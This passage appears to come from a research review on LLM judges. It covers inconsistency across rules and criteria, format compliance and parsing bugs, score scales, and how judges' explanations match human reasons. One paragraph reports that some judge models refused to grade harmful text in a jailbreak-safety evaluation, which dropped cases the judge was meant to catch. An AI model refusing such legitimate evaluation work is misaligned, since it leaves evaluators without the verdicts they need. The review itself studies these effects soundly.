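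Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward for a whole-set verdict rose with its probability of matching the highest of the original model's separate verdicts. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of whole-set verdicts but only 3.7% of single-rule verdicts. This made Gemma's whole-set verdicts stricter, which is an improvement only if the separate verdicts were right. The researchers accept that a developer could just as well train the separate verdicts to match the whole-set ones.

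The third remedy, RuleForge, rewrites the rules without changing the judge. One model looks for cases where the rules are ambiguous, and another revises the rules to reduce the ambiguity. The researchers ran this process ten times and tested the two most promising rule sets with Gemma. With these sets, 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, while about 4% became inconsistent. Both sets specified which rules take priority and added exemptions.

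Part of this gain may come from the test setup. The researchers also included any rules about priority in the separate calls, so the judge could apply the same exemptions in both settings. Inconsistency could then fall because the separate verdicts became more lenient, even if the judge caught no more violations in the whole set.

### Whether other rules should affect a verdict

A lawyer might object to using single-rule verdicts as the standard, because courts read a law as a whole and try to interpret its provisions so that they don't contradict each other. Liao and colleagues reply that legal systems handle interactions between rules openly. The US Constitution, for example, says that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A judge model, however, can weaken a rule without anyone having decided that it should. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) add in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation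 for Artificial Intelligence* that courts also limit differences in interpretation through precedents and appeals, which have no equivalent in methods for training AI models on written principles.

This reply is less convincing for style rules. The set includes both "Be concise and conversational" and "Be thorough but efficient". A long answer to a complicated question may break the first rule taken alone but still be a reasonable way to satisfy both, so some of the leniency may be good judgment. The melatonin verdict is harder to defend this way, because none of the other rules clearly permits personal advice about a child's dose.

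Liao and colleagues also ran a version that restored the Model Spec's five levels of priority. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for Olmo. They then counted a missed violation only if it broke a top-level rule, which lower-level rules can't override. Inconsistency was still at least 20% for every judge. This is their best evidence that the leniency goes beyond a sensible reading of the rules, although it still depends on the separate verdicts on those rules being correct.

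### Whether separate calls are more accurate

The Model Spec has no official list of correct verdicts, so Liao and colleagues could measure consistency but not accuracy. Pan and colleagues could measure accuracy because they had reference labels for individual criteria in RUBRICEVAL. When GPT-4.1 gave reasons before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with a separate call for each criterion and 70.4% with one call for all the criteria. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

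The benchmark probably exaggerates this difference because it contains only criteria on which four judges had disagreed in a single call, and because its labels come from models that considered each criterion separately.

Separate calls may also make different judges agree more. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. With a single call and no reasons, the average score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%. Because the second setup also added reasons, separate calls may explain only part of the narrower range.

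*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on HealthBench's medical conversations. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is low mainly because a single changed verdict prevents a full match. If a conversation had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, 88.7% agreement would produce a full match only 30% of the time.

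Other tests by Yu and colleagues showed that the amount and relevance of the added material both affect scores. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations, which should have no effect, also changed the model's scores. Scores could move in either direction. In one example, judging three criteria together raised a score for comprehension from 3 to 4 and lowered one for factual support from 3 to 2.

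Yu and colleagues trained judges to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones, which raised Qwen3-32B's agreement between the two on ResearchQA from 72% to 88%. They assumed that the separate verdicts were the better ones, but their own comparison with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench gives little support for this. Before training, the judges agreed with GPT-4.1 as follows:

| Judge | One call per criterion | One call for all |
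|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smaller judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged all the criteria together. The training then made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, so this comparison doesn't show that joint judging is better, but it does show that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

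*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that separating criteria had little average effect on judges' agreement with people, and that it lowered agreement for all twelve judges when they also had to write explanations. This is compatible with the results on multi-rule inconsistency. The PRIMEAPE judges compared two responses on five criteria, so being more lenient toward both might not change which one won. The study also measured average agreement with human preferences, which can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

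### The order of the criteria

If a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order in the prompt can affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. They rotated the list of criteria so that each one appeared equally often in every position.

A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On a five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 points for Gemma 3 12B to 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B, both on summaries. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for the coherence of summaries. The researchers prompted the judges to give scores without explanations and turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning, so the effect might be smaller for a judge that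 reasons about each criterion.

Averaging scores over several orders helps some judges. For GPT-OSS-20B on stories, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.20 with one fixed order to 0.29 with several, using the same number of runs. The improvement was statistically significant in only 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

### Hidden weighting

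When a judge gives an overall verdict as well as separate scores, the verdict depends on how much weight each criterion gets. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges compared responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, then gave an overall preference. Across the models they graded, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score, and the conciseness score only weakly.

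This suggests that the judges gave style extra weight, but correlations can't prove it. Models with better style may also be more correct, and a judge that already prefers a response may score its style generously. Safety scores were nearly identical for most models, so they could hardly have correlated with anything, even if the judges weighted safety heavily.

A regression can test whether the separate scores explain the overall verdict at all:

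overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + … + error

Schematic adherence is the share of variation (R²) in a judge's overall verdict that its scores on the separate criteria explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements ranging from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. An R² of 0.10 means the overall verdict depends mostly on something other than the stated scores, which could be an unstated criterion or randomness. But a high R² doesn't show that the weights are right, since a judge that based its verdict only on its style score would have an R² of 1. Developers can avoid hidden weighting by choosing the weights themselves and having software calculate the total from the separate scores.

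### Criteria that favor different responses

Separate scores are useful only if the judge can prefer different responses on different criteria. Suppose one solution to a geometry problem is short and another explores several approaches. The judge should prefer the first on efficiency and the second on exploration. A judge that always picks the solution it rates higher overall would choose the same one for both criteria.

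*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge changes its preference when the criterion changes. It has 425 prompts with images, each with two responses, and 1,425 human verdicts on single criteria. In 315 of the prompts, at least two criteria favor different responses. The researchers tested 25 models that can process images and showed them one criterion at a time, so other criteria in the prompt could not affect the results.

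They used three measures:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the judge is right about every criterion.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the judge prefers different responses for at least one conflicting pair of criteria.
- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge is right about both criteria.

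OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy:

| o4-mini | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on single criteria | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| Pluralistic accuracy | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| Trade-off sensitivity | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Conflict matching rate | 43.1% | 65.8% |

The low pluralistic accuracy comes mostly from errors on individual criteria adding up. An open-ended prompt has 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge that is right on each one 69.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 30% of prompts. Trade-off sensitivity is a better measure of whether the judge follows the criteria. o4-mini missed every conflict between criteria on about 35% of the open-ended prompts that had any.

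The pairs were harder than usual because the researchers discarded pairs where three strong models agreed about overall quality. The judges are also from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Training a judge on overall preferences can make it less sensitive to trade-offs between criteria. Before such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a trade-off sensitivity of 66.1% on reasoning tasks. Three judges built on it scored 62.4%, 49.5% and 22.0%. UnifiedReward, which scored 22.0%, was more accurate than the original model on single criteria (59.5% against 55.3%), so average accuracy alone would have made it look like the better judge.

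## Tests of whether judges return the required output format

A judge that checks ten criteria in one call has to return ten verdicts in a form that software can read. Even a judge that gives only one verdict may bury it in a paragraph, reach its output limit first, or refuse to answer. Researchers measure format compliance separately from accuracy because a verdict can be correct without being readable by the software, and vice versa.

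### Measures of format adherence

Suppose a prompt asks for nothing but a JSON object (JSON is a standard text format with named fields):

```
{"explanation": "The answer allows two weeks, not four days.",
 "verdict": "FAIL"}
```

Strict format compliance counts only outputs that match the required format exactly, so a judge that writes "Here is my evaluation:" before the required output breaks the format. A tolerant parser can still recover the verdict, which then counts toward the valid-verdict rate. That rate therefore depends on the parser as well as the judge. For the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, strict compliance averaged 76.9% and the valid-verdict rate averaged 90.5%.

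An output can also be valid but empty, such as a JSON object with both fields left blank. These outputs pass a syntax check but contain no verdict, so developers need to count them separately.

### How unreadable verdicts change a score

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 60 good and 40 bad. The software can't read 20 of the judge's verdicts, 5 on good answers and 15 on bad ones. Of the 80 readable verdicts, 72 are right.

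| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Calculation | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Counted as errors | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Counted as fails | (72 + 15) / 100 | 87% |

Counting unreadable verdicts as fails raises this judge's accuracy because most of them were on bad answers, for which "fail" is the correct verdict. If 15 had been on good answers and 5 on bad ones, its accuracy would be 77%.

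How the software handles unreadable verdicts also changes the score of the model being graded. If 80 of 100 verdicts are readable and 55 of those are passes, the model's pass rate is 69% when the software drops the unreadable verdicts and 55% when it counts them as fails. The true rate in this example is 60%.

The treatment of unreadable verdicts can change which judge scores higher. Mikhailov and colleagues count them as errors, which gives GPT-4o mini an accuracy of 46.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 46.2%. But the parser recovered 99.3% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and only 87.6% of Qwen's. On readable verdicts alone, Qwen would lead by about 53% to 47%, so it may be the better choice for a developer who can fix its formatting.

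Dropping unreadable outputs is most misleading when few outputs are readable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one extreme case, a benchmark's software could read only two of Gemma 4 31B's 1,000 answers on a task. Both were right, so Gemma scored 100.0% when unreadable answers were dropped and 0.2% when they were counted as errors. With standardized settings and an LLM judge to read the answers, it scored 70.9%.

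When Berriche and colleagues score models, they count an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong, but leave out a question if the judge's call fails. This is sensible because a failed judge call gives no information about the model's answer. But in a test of the judge, a failed call should count against the judge.

### Four formats tested separately from correctness

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) first tested whether judges returned the required output format, regardless of whether their verdicts were right. They had 37 models, from open models with under a billion parameters to GPT-4o, judge whether chatbot answers could harm a brand's reputation. They set the temperature to 0.5 to expose unstable formatting.

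| Requested format | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation, then the verdict at the end | Inconsistent |
| Verdict in double brackets, anywhere in the output | Reliable for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON object, with other text allowed around it | Reliable for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON object and nothing else | Reliable for only a few models |

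The two reliable formats mark the verdict clearly and allow other text around it. A format that requires the verdict at the end fails if the judge adds even one remark after it.

Biskupski and Kleber chose JSON as the output format, allowed other text alongside it, and kept the 30 models that they considered able to produce it at least 90% of the time. This cutoff is rough because the test had only 15 items. If each model judged each item once, two failures would put it below the cutoff, and a model that formats exactly 90% of its outputs correctly would miss the cutoff about 45% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors were missing closing brackets and stray spaces in field names. The researchers made the parser more tolerant because they wanted to keep such a prominent model.

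The best 12 models later judged 534 items from eight datasets. Most formatted about 99% of their outputs correctly, but some combinations of model, prompt and data did much worse. With a long prompt that included worked examples, models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% of outputs correctly on jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers). GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to grade harmful text. Dropping these refusals would remove some of the cases that a safety judge is meant to catch.

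Three judges also sometimes answered "somewhat_similar" when asked to choose between "similar" and "not_similar" for a pair of statements. The JSON was correct, and the answer may have described the pair fairly, but the software couldn't process it.

### Cut-off output and enforced schemas

In a pilot for the repeatability study described earlier, Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare two answers and give a verdict of A, B or tie in ordinary text. The software couldn't parse about 24% of Gemini's verdicts but parsed almost all of Haiku's.

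Gemini's unreadable outputs reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict, though explanations for this prompt normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks Gemini got stuck repeating itself, probably because the pilot limited its internal reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum allowed. The pilot didn't test a larger reasoning budget, so it doesn't confirm this explanation or show how often Gemini fails at its usual settings.

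For the main study, Ayyagari enforced a schema, a description of the required fields and their permitted values. Enforcing a schema means the software blocks any token that would violate it. Gemini had to return an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie, and the Claude judges had to submit the same fields through a tool call. Parse failures fell to about zero, and at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid on every benchmark.

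It isn't obvious why this worked so well. The constraint still allows endless repetition inside the explanation field, so a judge stuck in a loop should still have hit the length limit before giving a verdict. Ayyagari suggests that the constraint also steered the model away from repetition. As a precaution, the software checked each run and stopped if more than 1% of verdicts were unreadable.

Berriche and colleagues had far fewer format failures in a much larger test. Their judge, GPT-5.4, graded 486,620 answers and had to return a JSON object with the extracted answer, a verdict and a one-sentence justification. The output had the right form in 100.0% of multiple-choice calls and 99.99% of open-ended ones. Besides the choice of model, the short justification probably helped, since it made the output unlikely to exceed the length limit.

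The verdicts themselves were slightly less reliable. Human checkers agreed with all 80 in a random sample, but with only 113 of 120 (94.2%) in a sample of difficult cases. Two of the seven errors occurred because the instructions described the wrong answer format for a true-or-false task. The researchers corrected the instructions before calculating the benchmark scores.

### Failures by language and prompt

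A judge that returns the required format in one setting may not do so in another. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight judges grade code comments that models had written in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The judges returned JSON with a list of errors and an overall rating. The researchers tried four prompting methods and translated the entire prompts, including the JSON field names.

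Most judges rarely failed to return the required format, but gpt-oss-20b returned unreadable output for more than 20% of prompts. Qwen3-VL-235B nearly always returned valid JSON, but when told to reason step by step, it gave empty outputs more than 60% of the time in Polish and more than 80% of the time in Dutch. The other prompts did not cause this problem. Failures were slightly more common in languages other than English, but Katzy and colleagues found no pattern that would let a developer predict them. Step-by-step prompts also gave the highest average agreement with human experts, which is a reason not to avoid them altogether.

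Empty output is particularly risky when the judge's task is to list errors, because an empty list is also the correct result for a flawless comment. If the software treated the empty outputs as valid, most of the Dutch comments would appear to have no errors. Developers can avoid this by requiring the judge to write something like "no errors found" when it finds none.

The judge in the cybersecurity audit was supposed to write "NONE" if the tested model never settled on an answer. In one case, the model mentioned the right category of software weakness, then contradicted itself and never chose one. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 94.6% of the "NONE" results it checked.

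### A parser that turned "INCORRECT" into "CORRECT"

A parser can also recover a verdict from every output and still get the verdicts wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how often small models abandon a right answer when the user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled each answer as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear. The first run produced these counts:

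| Verdict | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

The results also implied that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had initially answered every trivia question correctly. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read conversations in which it gave a wrong answer. Their parser worked roughly like this:

```
if the output contains "CORRECT", record CORRECT
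otherwise, if it contains "INCORRECT", record INCORRECT
```

The parser checked for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it never reached the check for "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil changed the parser to match whole words and check for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the models' answers, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

The valid-verdict rate can't reveal a parsing bug like this. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any of them. This check catches extreme errors, but a parser that misread one verdict in twenty would leave a believable distribution. Running the parser on a few sample outputs for each permitted verdict would catch more of these bugs.

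### What enforced schemas can and can't fix

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes between format constraints, which enforce only the form of the output, and validity constraints, which also limit the possible answers. If the permitted answers are "similar" and "not_similar", only a validity constraint would block "somewhat_similar". But the judge must then choose one of the two permitted answers, which hides that the pair was a borderline case. A judge that would otherwise have refused may likewise return an arbitrary verdict. Adding permitted answers such as "unsure" and "cannot judge" would preserve this information.

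No schema can make a verdict correct. When Laddha and colleagues limited small judges to ten tokens, the results included:

| Judge | Readable verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.99% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.0% | 43.2% |

Even if every one of Llama's unreadable verdicts had been right, its accuracy would have been only 49%.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap when models extracted information from various sources. All 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing a schema for three models on 115 items changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid outputs rose by 9.6 points for both Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The fall was only seven outputs, so it may be due to chance,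 but enforcement didn't guarantee valid output.

### Whether the format changes the verdict

Forcing a model to write JSON might also change its decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested one version of this concern with eight models that approved or denied requests, some of which included an irrelevant emotional story. The story changed decisions by −0.8 percentage points in free text and −0.5 points with JSON. Both intervals ran from about −4 to +3 points, so a large effect of the format on this bias is unlikely, but the test doesn't show whether the format changed individual decisions. The software recovered all of the free-text decisions but only 96.0% of the JSON ones, so JSON isn't always easier to parse.

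Biskupski and Kleber found that asking for the verdict before the explanation made judges, especially small ones, slightly less accurate on average. Ayyagari's schema avoided this by putting the explanation first. Researchers could directly test how enforcing a schema affects accuracy by running the same judge and prompt with and without one, then comparing both sets of verdicts with reference labels.

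### Effects of the score scale

The required format often includes a score scale, and changing the scale can change the scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on items from six benchmarks. The judges scored the items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could give fractional scores, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10.

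They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + error variance)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls when one rater is consistently stricter. If people score three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1. The variance is 1 between answers and 0.5 between raters, with no error, so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

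Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range and found that each judge's scores were similar across scales for fairly objective tasks, such as rating how close two sentences are in meaning. The scores were much less similar across scales for MT-Bench conversations and SummEval summaries. Some of this difference may be random, because the judges ran at temperature 1 and repeated scores may vary more on subjective tasks.

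Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. Across all tasks, the judges' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. The students may also have used the scales differently, so the judges may not be the reason agreement varied. There were only 25 items per benchmark, and the best scale varied between benchmarks. The study is therefore weak evidence that 0 to 5 is the best scale in general. It is stronger evidence against converting scores from one scale to another. For example, a developer who replaces a 0-to-10 scale with a 0-to-5 scale can't assume that a pass mark of 7 becomes 3.5.

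## Comparisons of judges' explanations with human reasons

Most judges return an explanation with the verdict, and people use it to decide whether to trust the verdict or how to improve the output. Explanations are harder to test than verdicts, because there are many ways to justify a correct verdict and no single right text to compare them with. Researchers therefore test separate qualities:

- **Support:** whether the explanation argues for the verdict that the judge gave.
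- **Truth:** whether its claims are correct.
- **Coverage:** whether it includes the reasons that matter most.
- **Location:** whether it points to the place where the fault occurs.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps someone fix the output.

An explanation can support a judge's verdict without being true or finding the real fault. One question in the PRIMEAPE benchmark asks for Chris Tucker's first film. Response A correctly names House Party 3, while response B wrongly gives Panther as its final answer. Suppose a judge writes, "Response B is more truthful because it names Tucker's real debut, Panther, while response A names a later film." This explanation supports a verdict for B, but its central claim is false. It also places the fault in the wrong response, so a developer who acted on it would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

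Comparisons with human reasons can't measure faithfulness, that is, whether the stated reasons in fact produced the verdict.

### PRIMEAPE's results by language and criterion

Mikhailov and colleagues built PRIMEAPE from 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on five criteria and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. Twelve LLM judges then evaluated the same pairs with and without explanations. The judges ranged from Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

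Annotators chose "tie" so often that a judge could be fairly accurate by always doing the same. The researchers therefore relied on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the judge's uses of the label are right, and how many of the annotators' uses the judge reproduces. Macro-F1 is the average over A, B and tie. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on average, when it judged all five criteria in one call without explanations:

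| Criterion | Ties among human labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 49.1 | 22.9 |

Judges picked a winner far more often than the annotators did. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and two Llama judges were right only 6% of the time because they almost never declared a tie.

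The judges agreed with annotators best in Hindi, where the median macro-F1 was 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. This doesn't show that the judges understand Hindi best, because different annotators probably used the tie option differently. On naturalness, annotators called 2.5% of the Hindi pairs ties but 95.1% of the French ones. Always giving the most common label scored 48.8 on French naturalness, while the best judge scored 32.9. Only one annotator labeled each pair, and a second person reviewed the work, so the study couldn't measure how often two annotators would have agreed.

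### Explanations that support a wrong verdict

Mikhailov and colleagues tested support automatically with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. They used the model to estimate how likely the explanation was to imply each of three statements: "Response A is better than Response B," the reverse, and that the two are equally good. They took the most probable statement as the verdict that the explanation implies, and compared it with both the judge's verdict and the human label.

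The researchers first tested whether the model could recover annotators' verdicts from the annotators' own explanations. It did so 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. It classified all 13 Yoruba explanations stating that response B was best in every respect as favoring A. The researchers left Yoruba out of this part of the study.

When a judge's verdict differed from the human label, the NLI model still recovered the judge's verdict from about 66% of the explanations. As a check, people read 390 of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the question or the responses. They recovered the wrong verdict from 87% of the 194 explanations that defended one and the right verdict from 2%, and in most other cases they couldn't tell. They recovered the wrong verdict from 92% of these explanations in English, 85% in Norwegian and 83% in Urdu.

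The 2% was almost bound to be low, because an explanation can hardly support two verdicts at once. The comparison with correct verdicts is more informative. Readers recovered the correct verdicts from 85% of the explanations, so how well an explanation supported its verdict did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

Many explanations state the verdict ("Response B is better because..."), which makes it easy to recover. The researchers therefore repeated the NLI test after deleting every sentence that contained words such as "better" or "equally". The model still recovered the wrong verdict from 59.0% of the explanations and the right one from 22.5%.

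The judge's explanations matched the annotators' reasons more closely when its verdicts were right. Mikhailov and colleagues measured coverage as the average probability, according to the NLI model, that the judge's explanation implies each sentence of the human one. When the judge assessed all criteria in one call, coverage was 35.9% for correct verdicts and 21.0% for wrong ones. Part of this gap would appear whatever reasons the judge gave, because human explanations often include a sentence such as "Response A is the best overall", which an explanation for choosing B can't imply. The researchers also didn't check the coverage scores against human judgments.

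Coverage of the human reasons ranged from 20.6% in French to 33.2% in Spanish. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations matched its own verdicts most often, but Claude Sonnet 4's covered more of the human reasons.

### Critiques of an agent's steps

When an agent takes dozens of steps, a useful critique has to say which step went wrong and why. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had people grade the two parts separately. The agents handled customer-service requests or data-analysis tasks. Three judges (Qwen3-235B and two versions of GPT-OSS-120B, with low and high reasoning effort) read each step together with everything before it, decided whether it contained an error, and explained why. Three experienced data scientists then gave each reported error one of three labels:

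- "Spot on"
- "Correct location but poor reasoning"
- "Should not have flagged"

The three people agreed well on the 15 runs they all graded (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). The best judge found the right location about 88% of the time, and about 65% of the time it also gave good reasons. Its explanation was therefore poor for about a quarter of the errors it located correctly. A developer could still find the faulty step from such a critique but might fix the wrong thing.

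Counsel can't measure how many errors the judges missed, because its annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had reported an error, and graded only the reported steps. Even this took 20 to 30 minutes per run. If a run contains ten errors, a judge that reports two of them and nothing else scores 100%, while a judge that reports nine and raises one false alarm scores 90%, although the second judge is far more useful for finding errors.

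The annotators could also see the later steps of each run, which the judges couldn't, so some of the judges' mistakes may have been reasonable given the steps they had. But annotators who read a plausible critique before looking at the step may have accepted it too easily.

### Matching reasons one by one

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the omissions that judges and clinicians found in medical answers. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with medical training. In one case, a judge and a clinician both called an answer about pregnancy incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia. When both considered an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

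Many of the shared verdicts may have been coincidences, because the judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and guessing would give 0.5. With one of its prompts, GPT-5 mini called nearly every answer in one dataset incomplete, so it agreed with the clinicians whenever they found a serious omission.

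A judge whose reason differs from the clinicians' isn't necessarily wrong, since the answer about pregnancy may have lacked both kinds of advice. The judges' mistakes are clearer where the verdicts differed. When judges flagged answers that clinicians considered complete, 50% to 81% of the errors, depending on the setup, came from treating a minor gap as important. When they passed incomplete answers, 49% to 77% of the errors came from missing the omission entirely. Better instructions about what counts as important might reduce the first kind of error, but probably not the second.

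Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned the matching of reasons into a score. They started from HelpSteer3, a set of expert preferences with written reasons, and had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points. The result is HelpSteer3-Atomic. Their testing method, MetaJudge, works as follows:

1. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict.
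2. Another LLM compares these with the expert's points and scores each match from 0 to 1.
3. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague remark can't earn credit several times.
4. The total is divided by the number of expert points and averaged over all examples to give the judge's rationale consistency.

One user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B and made four points. Response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 made three of the four points, for a score of 75%. o3-mini made none. It praised B for its emoji and for labeling its ads "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check their length.

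The best of the 19 models tested scored about 0.4. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its goals during training. Here it means only that the judge gave the right verdict for reasons that differed from the expert's.

Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the experts' lists contain three to seven points and a judge that gives five reasons can match at most 71% of a list of seven. Another expert would probably choose some different points, so that expert's score would be a fairer target than 1.

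### Using an LLM to grade explanations

MetaJudge uses an LLM only to match reasons, but other studies use one to judge whether an explanation is good. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys these "judges of judges" and lists shared bias as an unsolved problem. If the grader makes the same factual error as the judge, such as treating *Panther* as Chris Tucker's first film, it will approve the false explanation.

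Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). Judges from the same model family agreed only slightly more (0.30) than judges from different families (0.29).

Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, trained a small model to write explanations by imitating GPT-OSS-120B, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They had a different model, Qwen-3-VL-32B, accept or reject the results. To test this grader, they also replaced parts of each explanation with generic text. The grader accepted these shares:

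| Explanations | Summaries | Safety | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| Partly replaced with generic text | 68.0% | 33.8% | 84.6% |

The grader can detect differences in usefulness, as Ghari and colleagues conclude, but it also accepted most of the degraded explanations on two of the three tasks. Some of these may still have been useful, because part of the original text remained. A more basic problem is that the grader had to check whether an explanation was relevant, specific, substantial and connected to the task, but not whether it was true, so the explanation in favor of Panther could pass all four checks.

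One comparison in the medical study is clearly circular. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels for one dataset, HealthBench, by applying clinicians' checklists, and judges that applied the same checklists had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. On the other dataset, where clinicians had assessed the answers directly, judges with checklists had AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51. Some of the difference may come from the checklists, since an LLM had to write them for the second dataset. DeLucia and colleagues recognized the circularity and left the inflated results out of their analysis.

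Some LLM graders agree well with people. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra checked whether explanations were grounded in evidence. People accepted 238 of the 247 explanations that it accepted, or 96.4%. It rejected 33 that people accepted, about 12% of the explanations they considered grounded. A grader that rarely accepts explanations people would reject is useful for selecting good ones, even if it also rejects some good ones. GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.017 per explanation, compared with an estimated $0.60 for three people.

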